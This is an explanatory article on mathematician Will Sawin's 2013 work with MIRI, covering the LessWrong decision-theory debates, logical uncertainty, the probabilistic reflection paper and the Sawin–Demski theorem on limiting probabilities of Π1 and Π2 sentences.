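# Will Sawin's early work with MIRI on logic, probability and decision theory

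## Will Sawin and the decision theory debates of 2010 and 2011

Will Sawin is a mathematician who works in number theory and algebraic geometry. He earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and economics at Yale University in 2011 and a doctorate at Princeton University in 2016, where Nick Katz supervised his thesis on exponential sums. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at ETH Zürich and spent about six years on the faculty of Columbia University. He returned to Princeton in 2024 and is now its Fernholz Professor of Mathematics. He is known for applying étale cohomology, a tool of algebraic geometry, to exponential sums over finite fields.

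In 2013, before he finished his doctorate, Sawin also worked on logic and probability with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley called the Singularity Institute until that year. His main result there, which he wrote up with Abram Demski, is that if a computer's beliefs about arithmetic approach certainty about every true statement of one simple kind, the computer must give almost no credence to some true statements of a slightly more complex kind. Part of the interest in such beliefs came from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Between 2009 and 2011, contributors to LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, developed theories in which an agent reasons about its own program. Such an agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements it has not proved.

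### Sentences of arithmetic

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few axioms govern zero, the step from n to n + 1, addition and multiplication. The rest are instances of induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule of logic. A program can check whether a list is a proof, so by going through all possible lists it will eventually print every theorem of PA. No program can decide for every sentence whether it has a proof in PA. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that some true sentences of arithmetic have no proof in PA.

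Logicians classify the sentences of arithmetic by their form, counting how many times they alternate between "for every" and "there is". A Π1 sentence has the form "for every n, R(n)", where a program can check R(n) for any given n in finite time. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form whether or not it is ever proved. For n = 28, a program tries the primes below 28 until it reaches 5 + 23. PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, because the computation that exposes a counterexample amounts to a refutation in PA. But PA does not prove every true Π1 sentence. The sentence "no number encodes a proof in PA that 0 = 1", which expresses PA's own consistency, is Π1 and true, and PA cannot prove it.

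The twin prime conjecture is harder to test. It states that for every m there is an n greater than m such that n and n + 2 are both prime. Sentences of the form "for every m there is an n such that R(m, n)" are Π2. The negation of a Π2 sentence is equivalent to a Σ2 sentence, which has the form "there is an m such that for every n, R(m, n)". For the twin prime conjecture, the negation is that there are no twin primes beyond some m. A program searching above m = 100 finds 101 and 103, which settles one case and leaves infinitely many. If the search runs for years without result at some larger m, the next pair may still lie further out. A search alone can neither confirm nor refute a Π2 sentence, though a proof might settle it. Statements about programs can be of either type: "this program never halts" is Π1, and "this program halts on every input" is Π2.

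### Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory

The LessWrong debates started from puzzles in which the established decision theories give answers that many people find wrong. The oldest is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Omega, a being that predicts choices very reliably, sets out two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Omega makes its prediction and fills the boxes before the agent chooses.

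Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents of the boxes, and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case, so a causal agent takes both. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the results the agent can expect, given that it performs them. If Omega is right 99 percent of the time, taking one box has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential agent takes one box.

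Evidential reasoning does badly in other problems. Suppose a gene causes both throat abscesses and a liking for chewing gum, and gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Chewing is then evidence of having the gene, so an evidential agent may abstain, even though abstaining doesn't remove the gene and gives up the protection. This is a version of Solomon's problem. The causal answer, to chew, looks right here.

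In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed a theory under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but still follows causal decision theory's answer in Solomon's problem. He started from causal networks, graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects. The LessWrong wiki article *Timeless Decision Theory* describes two changes to these graphs. The first adds nodes for abstract computations whose results the agent does not yet know, such as the value of a long sum. The second makes the agent's decision one of these nodes, as the output of the computation the agent is running, wherever that computation occurs.

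Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), a reply to a rival proposal by Gary Drescher, explains how an agent following timeless decision theory (TDT) operates on the graph to make a choice. In Drescher's version, the agent picks the action that, by its own inferences, implies the facts it most prefers. In Yudkowsky's, the agent first conditions on what it knows about the starting state of its own decision process, which screens off whatever shaped that process. It then disconnects the decision node from its causes, sets it to each possible output in turn, works out what changes downstream, and compares the expected utilities.

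In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision node to both the agent's act and Omega's prediction, because Omega predicted by working out what the same computation would return. Setting the node to "one box" fills the opaque box and yields $1,000,000, while setting it to "both" empties the box and yields $1,000. In the gum case, the gene is not downstream of the decision, so setting the node doesn't change the gene, and the agent chews. The same reasoning leads two copies of one program to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The copies share a decision node, so setting it determines both moves.

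Yudkowsky regarded timeless decision theory as only part of a solution. An agent needs a causal graph to use the theory, which includes no method for finding one.

### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

TDT and its main competitor give different answers to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent must decide whether to pay after the coin has landed tails and Omega has explained these rules.

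An agent that updates on what it sees will refuse to pay, because the coin has already landed and paying would lose $100 with no chance of gaining the $10,000. TDT as Yudkowsky stated it gives this answer, because the agent includes the observed result of the toss in its graph before it compares options. But anyone who could choose a policy before the toss would choose to pay.

The programmer Wei Dai had grown tired of waiting for Yudkowsky to publish, and set out an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai describes an AI's decision algorithm that has its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must produce an output string Y. The proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent never uses X to rule out possible worlds. It keeps weighing all of them by their prior probabilities, and uses X only to identify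 where its output will take effect.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, put the theory in a compact form. Let f be a mapping that assigns an output to every possible input. Let E range over the possible histories of the world, let U(E) be the utility of a history, and let M(f, E) be the probability that the history is E if the agent's program computes f. The expected utility of a mapping is

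EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all histories E.

The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest value before it looks at any input. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X).

Counterfactual mugging has two mappings worth comparing, and M gives each side of the coin a probability of one half.

| Mapping | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
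| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent therefore pays, and Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor for this to hold. If Omega's prediction is right with probability q, the mapping that pays is worth ½ × q × $10,000 − $50, and the one that refuses is worth ½ × (1 − q) × $10,000, so paying is better when q exceeds 0.505. In Dai's post, the puzzle is a short program in which one branch runs S and the other runs Omega's model of S, so the agent has to estimate q by reasoning about code.

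In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010) was one of several contributors who defended paying against the obvious objection that an agent facing tails knows it lives in the world where paying is a pure loss. Under UDT, an agent that would bind itself in advance to pay, if it had the chance, can simply act as if it had done so. The disagreement is about whether to judge the choice after the toss, when paying costs $100 and gains nothing, or from the prior, where paying is part of the only policy that earns $4,950 on average. Over many such encounters, an agent that reliably pays does better than one that reliably refuses.

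McAllister's formula includes a fix that Dai had made to UDT1, the first version of UDT. In UDT1, the agent received its input and then chose the best output for that input alone. In Dai's counterexample, Omega copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. A copy that looks for the best output to input 1 has no reason to prefer A to B, and if both copies break the tie in the same way, they get nothing. Of the four mappings from {1, 2} to {A, B}, two assign the copies different options. An agent that chooses among whole mappings picks one of those two by a rule that both copies share, so each copy gets $10. Dai named this version UDT1.1.

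The theory also had problems, and the participants argued about many of them on a private mailing list called the "decision theory workshop". Dai later reposted some of these messages as *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. A message from April 2010 describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which Omega simulates the agent for 10^100 computation steps and predicts "one box" only if the simulation has answered "one box" by then. The agent has 10^200 free steps. If it uses them to think the problem through, the simulation will end before giving an answer, and the agent will find the box empty. The result depends less on the agent's final decision than on how soon its computation becomes predictable, which a formula over input-output mappings doesn't take into account.

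A message of January 2011 applies the point to two UDT agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Agent A must move within 10^100 steps, while agent B has vastly more. B can therefore simulate A and learn its move, and once B knows that move as a fixed fact, defecting is better for B whatever the move was. Dai's remedy, UDT2, lets an agent choose which program to become and when. A could become a program K that simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both become K within a time limit. B could then prove that A will defect unless B also becomes K, so B's best choice is to become K. Dai presented this as a promising direction but acknowledged that it still lacked a precise formulation.

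Sawin's part in the debate is unclear. No post of his on UDT or TDT has been found. The only post traced to the username Will_Sawin, *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, appeared on LessWrong on 9 June 2011 and is about ethics.

### The missing probabilities

All versions of UDT depend on the function M, which nobody had defined. Dai wrote of a "math intuition module" that would supply the numbers. Much of what M has to estimate is mathematical. If the agent can read the code of Omega's predictor, then the predictor's output is a fact about a program, as definite as the product of two large numbers. An agent that has not worked out the output is still uncertain about it, and can reduce that uncertainty by thinking, without any new observation. This kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. TDT also has to handle it, since the nodes that Yudkowsky added to causal networks stand for computations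 with unknown results.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts. Its rules give logically equivalent statements the same probability and give every logical truth a probability of 1. If an agent is also certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), it must be certain of every theorem, however long the shortest proof. PA either proves or refutes the statement "the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is even", so such an agent must give it a probability of 1 or 0. A real agent that has not computed the digit would want to give it a probability of one half.

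UDT adds a further difficulty because S is a fixed program that computes exactly one mapping, so "S computes f" is mathematically false for every other f. In classical logic anything follows from a falsehood, but the agent still has to compare what would happen under each mapping. To do that, it needs sensible probabilities for impossible worlds before it has found out that they are impossible.

A variant of counterfactual mugging shows how much depends on these numbers. In it, Omega replaces the coin with the parity of some distant digit of pi and asks for the $100 if the digit is odd. An agent whose prior gives each parity a probability of one half calculates the same expected values as before, $4,950 for paying and nothing for refusing, so it pays. If the prior already contains the correct digit, and the digit is odd, paying is worth −$100 and the agent refuses. The advice therefore depends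 on how much mathematics the agent had worked out before it chose its policy. The advice to pay also sounds odd once the agent has calculated the digit, since Omega is then asking for money based on a fact no more contingent than 2 + 2 = 4.

In 2009 Yudkowsky called reasoning under logical uncertainty a huge unsolved problem of AI. In Dai's 2011 UDT2 proposal, the module that assigns probabilities runs continuously and refines them, so the agent can interrupt it at any time and act on its current probabilities. Dai did not specify where these probabilities should start or what values they should approach, and researchers at MIRI's 2013 workshops worked on both questions.

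## The 2013 paper on defining truth with probabilities

In March 2013 MIRI released an early draft of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. It concerns a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. The four proved that the system's beliefs about its own probabilities can be right to any finite precision, though not exactly. Dai had left open where an agent's probabilities should start and what values they should approach. The paper bears only on the second question.

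### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI became interested in the subject because of a problem about programs that rewrite themselves. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove in PA that the action is safe, and it is considering replacing itself with a faster program that follows the same rule. The obvious argument for the replacement is that the new program will act only on theorems of PA, and theorems of PA are true. To complete this argument, the AI must prove "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that PA proves such a sentence only if it also proves φ. If PA proved "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would therefore prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, the AI cannot prove in PA that every theorem of PA is true.

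In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Yudkowsky explained that an AI built in the most obvious way would have to give each successor weaker mathematics than its own, because a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle. Logicians can strengthen PA with axioms that partly express its soundness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* explains, but the stronger theory cannot prove its own soundness either. Christiano thought a system might assign well-behaved probabilities to statements about itself that it could not prove.

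### Tarski's theorem

To state that all its beliefs are true, a system needs a way to express truth. Logicians give each sentence φ a code number, written 'φ', so that formulas of arithmetic can express many properties of sentences, such as being a theorem of PA. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can express truth. In the version given in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), the language of arithmetic has no formula True(x) such that, for every sentence φ of that language, True('φ') holds exactly when φ holds.

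The proof uses the liar sentence. The diagonal lemma, a standard result, gives for any formula F(x) a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to F('G'). If True(x) existed, applying the lemma to "not True(x)" would give a sentence G equivalent to "not True('G')". But G would also be equivalent to True('G'), because True expresses truth, and these two equivalences contradict each other.

One common response is to discuss the truth of sentences only in a separate, richer language. Another is to count sentences like the liar as neither true nor false. According to the draft's introduction, which MIRI excerpted in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, the second approach leaves too much undefined, including many properties that matter to anyone interested in self-reference. The four proposed to give every sentence a probability instead.

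Tarski's theorem still limits what such probabilities can be. If a formula of arithmetic defined a probability function that gave 1 to every true arithmetical sentence and 0 to every false one, then "x has probability 1" would define truth, which the theorem rules out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* uses this argument to show that no arithmetically definable probability function can be right about all of arithmetic. The 2013 paper instead adds a new symbol for probability to the language and requires only that the system's beliefs about the symbol match its actual probabilities.

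### Coherence and reflection

Let T be a theory such as PA, and let P be a function that gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1. P is coherent if it satisfies the following conditions:

- Every logical truth has probability 1 and every contradiction has probability 0.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- For all sentences φ and ψ, P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

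The paper's own definition uses models, the mathematical structures in which sentences are true or false. P is coherent if there is a way to draw a model at random so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the chance that φ is true in it. The two definitions are equivalent. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* describes how to get from the conditions to a random model. The procedure goes through a list of all sentences and, at each one not yet settled, adds either the sentence or its negation, with the probabilities that P gives them conditional on the choices so far. The result is a complete and consistent theory that contains φ with probability P(φ). Since every consistent theory has a model, this gives the random model.

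If a coherent P assigns probability 1 to PA's axioms, it also assigns probability 1 to every theorem of PA, so only sentences that PA can neither prove nor disprove can have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Such a P describes the beliefs of a reasoner that has already found every proof.

Now add a symbol P to the language, so that sentences can mention probabilities. In what follows, P(φ) is the actual probability of φ, while P('φ') is an expression inside the language that refers to it. The reflection principle requires, for every sentence φ of the enlarged language and all rational numbers a and b:

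if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If the system gives a sentence probability 0.62, for instance, it must be certain that the probability lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and also between 0.6199 and 0.6201.

A probabilistic version of the liar sentence illustrates the principle. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that T proves equivalent to P('G') < 0.3. Suppose P(G) is below 0.3. Then −1 < P(G) < 0.3, so by reflection the system assigns probability 1 to P('G') < 0.3. That is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose instead that P(G) is above 0.3. Then 0.3 < P(G) < 2, so the system assigns probability 1 to P('G') > 0.3. That implies G is false, so P(G) = 0, which is again a contradiction. Therefore P(G) = 0.3.

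The system then assigns probability 1 to P('G') lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and likewise for every narrower interval around 0.3 with rational endpoints. But G is the statement that P('G') is below 0.3, so the system assigns probability 0.3 to P('G') being below 0.3 and probability 0.7 to its being 0.3 or more.

The inequalities in the principle must be strict. If the principle instead said that a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b requires certainty that a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b, then P(G) could not be 0.3. Setting both a and b to 0.3 would make the system certain that P('G') is exactly 0.3, which makes G false, so P(G) would have to be 0. Other values of P(G) would fail as before, so no P could satisfy this version.

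Some readers of the draft worried that the one-way arrow made the principle too weak. One asked whether P could satisfy it trivially by assigning probability 1 to every statement of the form a < P('φ') < b. Coherence rules that out, since P can't assign probability 1 both to P('φ') being below 0.5 and to its being above 0.5. A converse also follows. If P assigns any positive probability to a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b, then P(φ) lies between a and b, because otherwise reflection would require P to assign probability 1 to P('φ') being outside the interval.

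### Why such probabilities exist

The argument so far shows what P(G) must be if a reflective P exists. To prove that one exists, the four treated each possible P as a point with infinitely many coordinates, one for each sentence. Let A be the set of coherent functions that give T probability 1. A is not empty, because T has a model, and the function that gives probability 1 to the sentences true in that model and 0 to the rest is in A. A is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in A is also in A. It is also compact, meaning that every sequence of functions in A has a subsequence whose values converge, for each sentence, to those of a function in A.

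The next step is to define a map f from A to subsets of A. For a given P, consider all sentences a < P('φ') < b where a and b are rational and P(φ) lies between them. Together, these sentences describe P to every finite precision. Let f(P) be the set of all functions in A that assign probability 1 to each of these sentences. Since T places no restriction on the new symbol, some model of T satisfies them all, so f(P) is never empty. It is also convex, since a weighted average of two functions that assign probability 1 to a sentence does so too.

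P is reflective if it belongs to f(P), because it then assigns probability 1 to the description of itself. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a P if the map f also has a closed graph. This means that if P₁, P₂, … converge to P, and Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, with each Qₙ in f(Pₙ), then Q is in f(P). To check this, take any sentence φ with a < P(φ) < b. Since the inequalities are strict, a < Pₙ(φ) < b also holds from some n onward. Each of those Qₙ assigns probability 1 to the sentence a < P('φ') < b, and so does their limit Q.

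The sentence G shows why the map has to produce sets. Every function in f(P) gives G probability 1 if P(G) = 0.2, and probability 0 if P(G) = 0.5. A map that produced a single output and jumped from 1 to 0 at 0.3 might have no value at which input and output agree. But when P(G) is exactly 0.3, the description of P doesn't settle whether P('G') is slightly below 0.3, so f(P) contains functions that give G any probability from 0 to 1, including 0.3.

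The draft's first statement of the theorem had a mistake that made it trivial. It required reflection only for sentences without the new symbol, and a P that took only the values 0 and 1 could satisfy that. A reader noticed this in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. The proof already covered the whole language, so only the statement had to change.

### What the proof does not provide

Kakutani's theorem shows that a reflective P exists but doesn't give a way to find it. No program could compute one exactly. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that no program can even give every theorem of PA a value above ½ and every sentence that PA refutes a value below ½. Suppose a program did, and let D be a sentence equivalent to "the program gives 'D' a value below ½". If the program gives D a value below ½, PA can prove D by tracing the computation, so the value should have been above ½.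 If the value is not below ½, PA can refute D in the same way, so the value should have been below ½. A program might still produce guesses that approach a suitable P in the limit. Sawin and Demski studied systems of that kind, for which certainty about true Π1 sentences brings some self-knowledge, and later researchers found forms of reflection that such systems can satisfy.

The small errors in self-knowledge also have odd consequences. Let H be a sentence equivalent to P('H') < 1. If P(H) were below 1, reflection would make the system certain of H, so P(H) must be 1. The system is therefore certain that P('H') is less than 1. For every ordinary whole number n, it is also certain that P('H') is greater than 1 − 1/n. No ordinary real number satisfies all these conditions, so they can hold together only in nonstandard models, which contain infinitely large "whole numbers" and hence infinitely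 small fractions. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this argument to prove that every coherent, reflective P gives probability 0 to the standard models, whose whole numbers are just 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is a serious problem for a theory of belief about arithmetic, since arithmetic is supposed to be about those numbers. The proof depends on countable additivity, the rule that if each sentence in an infinite list has probability 1, they all hold together with probability 1. The same post constructs a measure on standard models that satisfies a form of reflection but obeys only the finite version of this rule.

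The system also cannot believe the reflection principle as a general law about itself. It is certain of H, and if it also believed that it was coherent and reflective, it could infer from P('H') < 1 that it was certain of H, and hence that P('H') = 1, a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves more generally that if a coherent P satisfies the reflection principle, it must give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies that principle. The researchers had hoped to start from a small positive probability and strengthen the system by repeatedly conditioning on the claim, but they could not condition on a claim with probability 0.

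These gaps matter for the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the result did not remove the obstacle, and that removing it would require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. The problem was still a topic at MIRI's workshop that December. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists the reports from that workshop, including one by Benja Fallenstein on an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent.

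Reflection also doesn't provide everything that updateless decision theory (UDT) needs. In an example from the comments on Yudkowsky's post, option B pays 5, while option A pays 10 if a sentence G is false and 0 if it is true. G is equivalent to P('G') < 0.1, so P(G) = 0.1 and A should be worth 9 on average. Suppose the system is certain that the agent will take B. Reflection then makes the system certain that P('the agent takes A') is smaller than any positive rational number, but puts no useful limit on the ratio of P('G and the agent takes A') to P('the agent takes A'). If an agent uses this ratio as the probability of G given A, it may get a value above ½. A then appears to be worth less than 5, so the agent takes B, as the system predicted. Another participant had found similar problems and concluded that applying the theory to UDT would need further ideas.

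### Philosophers' accounts

Philosophers working on self-referential probability have made different compromises. Catrin Campbell-Moore, who attended MIRI's November 2013 workshop in Oxford, adapted Saul Kripke's theory of truth in *How to express self-referential probability*. Kripke's method starts with no sentences settled as true or false and settles more of them in stages, but it never settles the liar sentence. In Campbell-Moore's version, an agent spreads its probability over possible worlds, and some sentences may never be settled in those worlds. The theory then gives only a range for their probability, in some cases the whole range from 0 to 1. It gives up the single number that the 2013 paper assigns to every sentence, but keeps an exact principle of introspection by stating it with a truth predicate. Under this principle, if it is true that a sentence has a particular probability,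 the agent is certain that this is true.

In *Probability for the revision theory of truth* (2019), Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb started from a theory in which one guesses the truth value of every sentence and then repeatedly revises the guesses. Ordinary sentences settle on one truth value, but the liar sentence keeps switching between true and false. They defined probabilities that track how often a sentence holds during these revisions. Under suitable constraints, the probability of φ equals the probability that φ is true. This principle is exact, but it concerns beliefs about truth, whereas reflection concerns beliefs about probability.

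*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) examines which basic laws hold when probability statements can apply to themselves. One of its results shows that those laws allow little exact self-knowledge. They are inconsistent with the rule "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1". To see why, let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, the rule would make it certain that λ has probability 1, and therefore certain that λ is false. So λ does not have probability 1, which is what λ states. This proves λ, and since the basic laws give every provable sentence probability 1, λ must also have probability 1, which is a contradiction.

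λ is the sentence H from above in different notation. The 2013 paper avoids the contradiction because, for each number below 1, its system assigns probability 1 to the claim that P('H') exceeds that number, but it never assigns probability 1 to the claim that P('H') equals 1. The 2022 result does not rule out models in which the stronger rule is true of every sentence, as long as the rule is not an axiom of the system. Philosophers came to these questions fairly late. In the abstract of a later talk, Horsten said that surprisingly little work had been done on such self-applicable probability and that the basic axioms were still unclear.

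### Sawin's connection to the paper

MIRI did not list Sawin among the paper's authors in March 2013. In *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth*, MIRI credits the idea to Christiano and its development to a series of workshops. Yudkowsky recalled that Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop with Herreshoff, Bárász and Yudkowsky. They spent most of the week proving that one version after another could not work, and found one that did only at the end.

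Any contribution by Sawin would have come later. According to MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page* (2013), the draft it posted that May dated from 2 April. A three-week workshop began on 3 April, and its participants found an improved version of the reflection principle. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists Sawin among the eight participants, but it gives the same eight names for the July workshop and calls both the "3rd Workshop". One list may be a copy of the other, so Sawin's attendance in April is uncertain. His part in the July work is clear, since MIRI's *New report* (2014) credits him and Demski with writing the report on that workshop's main result.

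## The theorem on Π1 and Π2 sentences, July 2013

At a MIRI workshop in Berkeley from 8 to 14 July 2013, participants worked partly on how a program should come to believe general statements about numbers. They started from a prior that Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, had published in 2012.

### Demski's prior

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* assigns probabilities to sentences by building a theory at random. The process draws sentences at random forever, with short sentences more likely than long ones, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually keeps it. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (2013), written up after a later workshop, describes a version in which the chance of drawing a sentence of length ℓ is proportional to 2^−ℓ.

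These probabilities are coherent. The process can never reject a logical truth, so it eventually draws and keeps each one. For any sentence A, it eventually keeps either A or its negation, but never both.

No program can carry out the process exactly, because no program can decide in general whether a list of sentences is consistent. Demski gave a program whose estimates converge to the probabilities. To estimate P(A), it draws sentences one at a time and after each draw searches t steps for a contradiction. If it finds one, it drops the newest sentence. Once the list contains A or its negation, the program records which one and starts again with a larger t. Undetected contradictions become rarer as t grows, so the fraction of runs that end in A tends to P(A). A program can also calculate the chances of the draws instead of sampling them. This gives a computable sequence of guesses P₁(A),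 P₂(A), … with limit P(A), so P is approximable.

Approximability is a weak property. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* points out that someone watching such a sequence never learns how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. But no program can compute a coherent P that is certain of PA, so nothing stronger is available.

Demski's prior can give every case of Goldbach's conjecture probability 1 and still give the conjecture itself a lower probability. Suppose the process starts with the axioms of PA, and the conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it. PA proves each single case, so every case has probability 1. But the sentence "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes" is consistent with PA and all these cases. The first draw has a fixed positive chance c of picking that sentence, and checking more even numbers does not change c, so the conjecture's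 probability is at most 1 − c. The program's guesses may rise as it verifies more cases, but their limit stays below 1. Demski acknowledged this at the end of the paper, writing that it fits the semantics of first-order logic but seems undesirable in some cases.

### Why not all universal sentences

An obvious repair is to require that examples can bring the probability of any true universal sentence as close to 1 as one likes. Let Eₙ be the conjunction of the cases ψ(0), …, ψ(n). The universal sentence implies Eₙ, so

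P(for every x, ψ(x) | Eₙ) = P(for every x, ψ(x)) / P(Eₙ).

If the universal sentence has positive probability, this ratio tends to 1 exactly when that probability equals the limit of P(Eₙ). The logician Haim Gaifman introduced this equality as a condition on probabilities in 1964. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) constructs priors that satisfy Gaifman's condition and learn universal hypotheses in the limit.

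Demski showed that in arithmetic the condition is far too strong. Suppose P assigns probability 1 to PA. PA proves every case of a true Π1 sentence, so each case has probability 1, and by Gaifman's condition the Π1 sentence does too. Every true Σ2 sentence follows from some true Π1 sentence, so it also has probability 1. The cases of a true Π3 sentence, which has one more "for every" in front, are true Σ2 sentences, so the Π3 sentence has probability 1 as well. The same argument applies at every higher level of complexity. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* gives a full proof that such a P assigns 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

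No computable sequence of guesses can have that limit, because a formula of arithmetic can describe the limit of any such sequence, and by Tarski's theorem no such formula can define truth. According to Demski, Hutter accepts this because the priors are meant to show how well a reasoner could learn if its mathematical beliefs were already correct. Demski wanted approximable probabilities that could express uncertainty about sentences the axioms leave open.

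### Π1 convergence

As a compromise, Demski asked for certainty only about true Π1 sentences. One attraction was that the consistency of a list of axioms can be stated as a Π1 sentence. A system with Π1 convergence would therefore become certain that PA is consistent, although PA cannot prove it, and that any other consistent list of axioms that a program can generate is consistent. Demski hoped that an AI could use this to adopt stronger axioms over time, which would be a step towards the self-trust that the Löbian obstacle blocks.

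Trusting lists of axioms might not help the system to trust itself, because the system is the limit of a sequence of guesses, and facts about limits are more complex than Π1. Demski found that it does help to some extent, because certainty about Π1 sentences carries over to Σ2 sentences. Suppose "there is an m such that for every n, R(m, n)" is true because m = 7 works. Then "for every n, R(7, n)" is a true Π1 sentence and has probability 1, so the Σ2 sentence it implies must also have probability 1.

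Suppose the guesses for some sentence A tend to 0.62. Then "There is a stage after which every guess for A lies between 0.61 and 0.63" is a true Σ2 sentence, so the system assigns it probability 1. The same holds for any narrower interval around 0.62. This is close to the reflection principle of the 2013 paper, but it uses a description of the program's guesses instead of a new symbol for probability.

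### The theorem and its proof

During the workshop Sawin proved that Π1 convergence has a price. In the form in which Demski reported the result, it assumes the following:

- A program computes a guess Pₙ(A) for every n and every sentence A, and for each A the guesses tend to a limit P(A).
- P is coherent.
- P gives probability 1 to the axioms of PA.
- P gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence.

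The conclusion is that P gives probability 0 to some true Π2 sentence.

A short proof starts from the step just described. Every true Σ2 sentence has probability 1. The negation of a false Π2 sentence is equivalent to a true Σ2 sentence, so every false Π2 sentence has probability 0. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence φ that PA proves equivalent to

"for every k ≥ 1 and every m there is an n > m such that Pₙ('φ') < 1/k".

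φ means that the guesses at its probability, Pₙ('φ'), fall below every positive threshold again and again. This is a Π2 sentence because a program can check whether Pₙ('φ') < 1/k for any given k and n.

Suppose φ is false. Then P(φ) = 0, so for every k the guesses eventually stay below 1/k. But then φ is true, a contradiction. So φ is true, and for every k its guesses fall below 1/k infinitely often. Since the guesses have a limit, that limit is 0.

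Accounts of the result differ slightly in strength. The phrase on MIRI's workshop page is "zero limiting probabilities", while the abstract of Sawin and Demski's report has "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities assigned to some short true Π2 statements". The abstract would fit a proof that fixes k in advance. For k = 1,000,000, let φₖ state that the guesses for φₖ fall below one in a million infinitely often. The same argument shows that φₖ is true and has a probability of at most one in a million. A larger k reduces this maximum and lengthens φₖ only by the few extra digits needed to write k. Moving k inside the sentence, as in φ, gives a single sentence with probability zero.

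### What each assumption does

If P need not be certain of true Π1 sentences, a false Π2 sentence can have positive probability, and assuming that φ is false no longer leads to a contradiction. Demski's prior, started from PA, is an example. Every true sentence is consistent with PA, so the process has some chance of drawing it first, and no true sentence gets probability 0.

Without approximability, P could assign 1 to true sentences and 0 to false ones. The proof then fails at the construction of φ, because φ has to describe the guesses of a particular program.

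Under coherence, if a Π1 sentence has probability 1, so does every Σ2 sentence it implies. A program can avoid the result by ignoring this requirement. It could give each Π1 sentence the value 1 until it finds a counterexample and 0 from then on, and give every other sentence ½ forever. No true Π2 sentence then gets 0, but these values don't reflect most of what PA proves.

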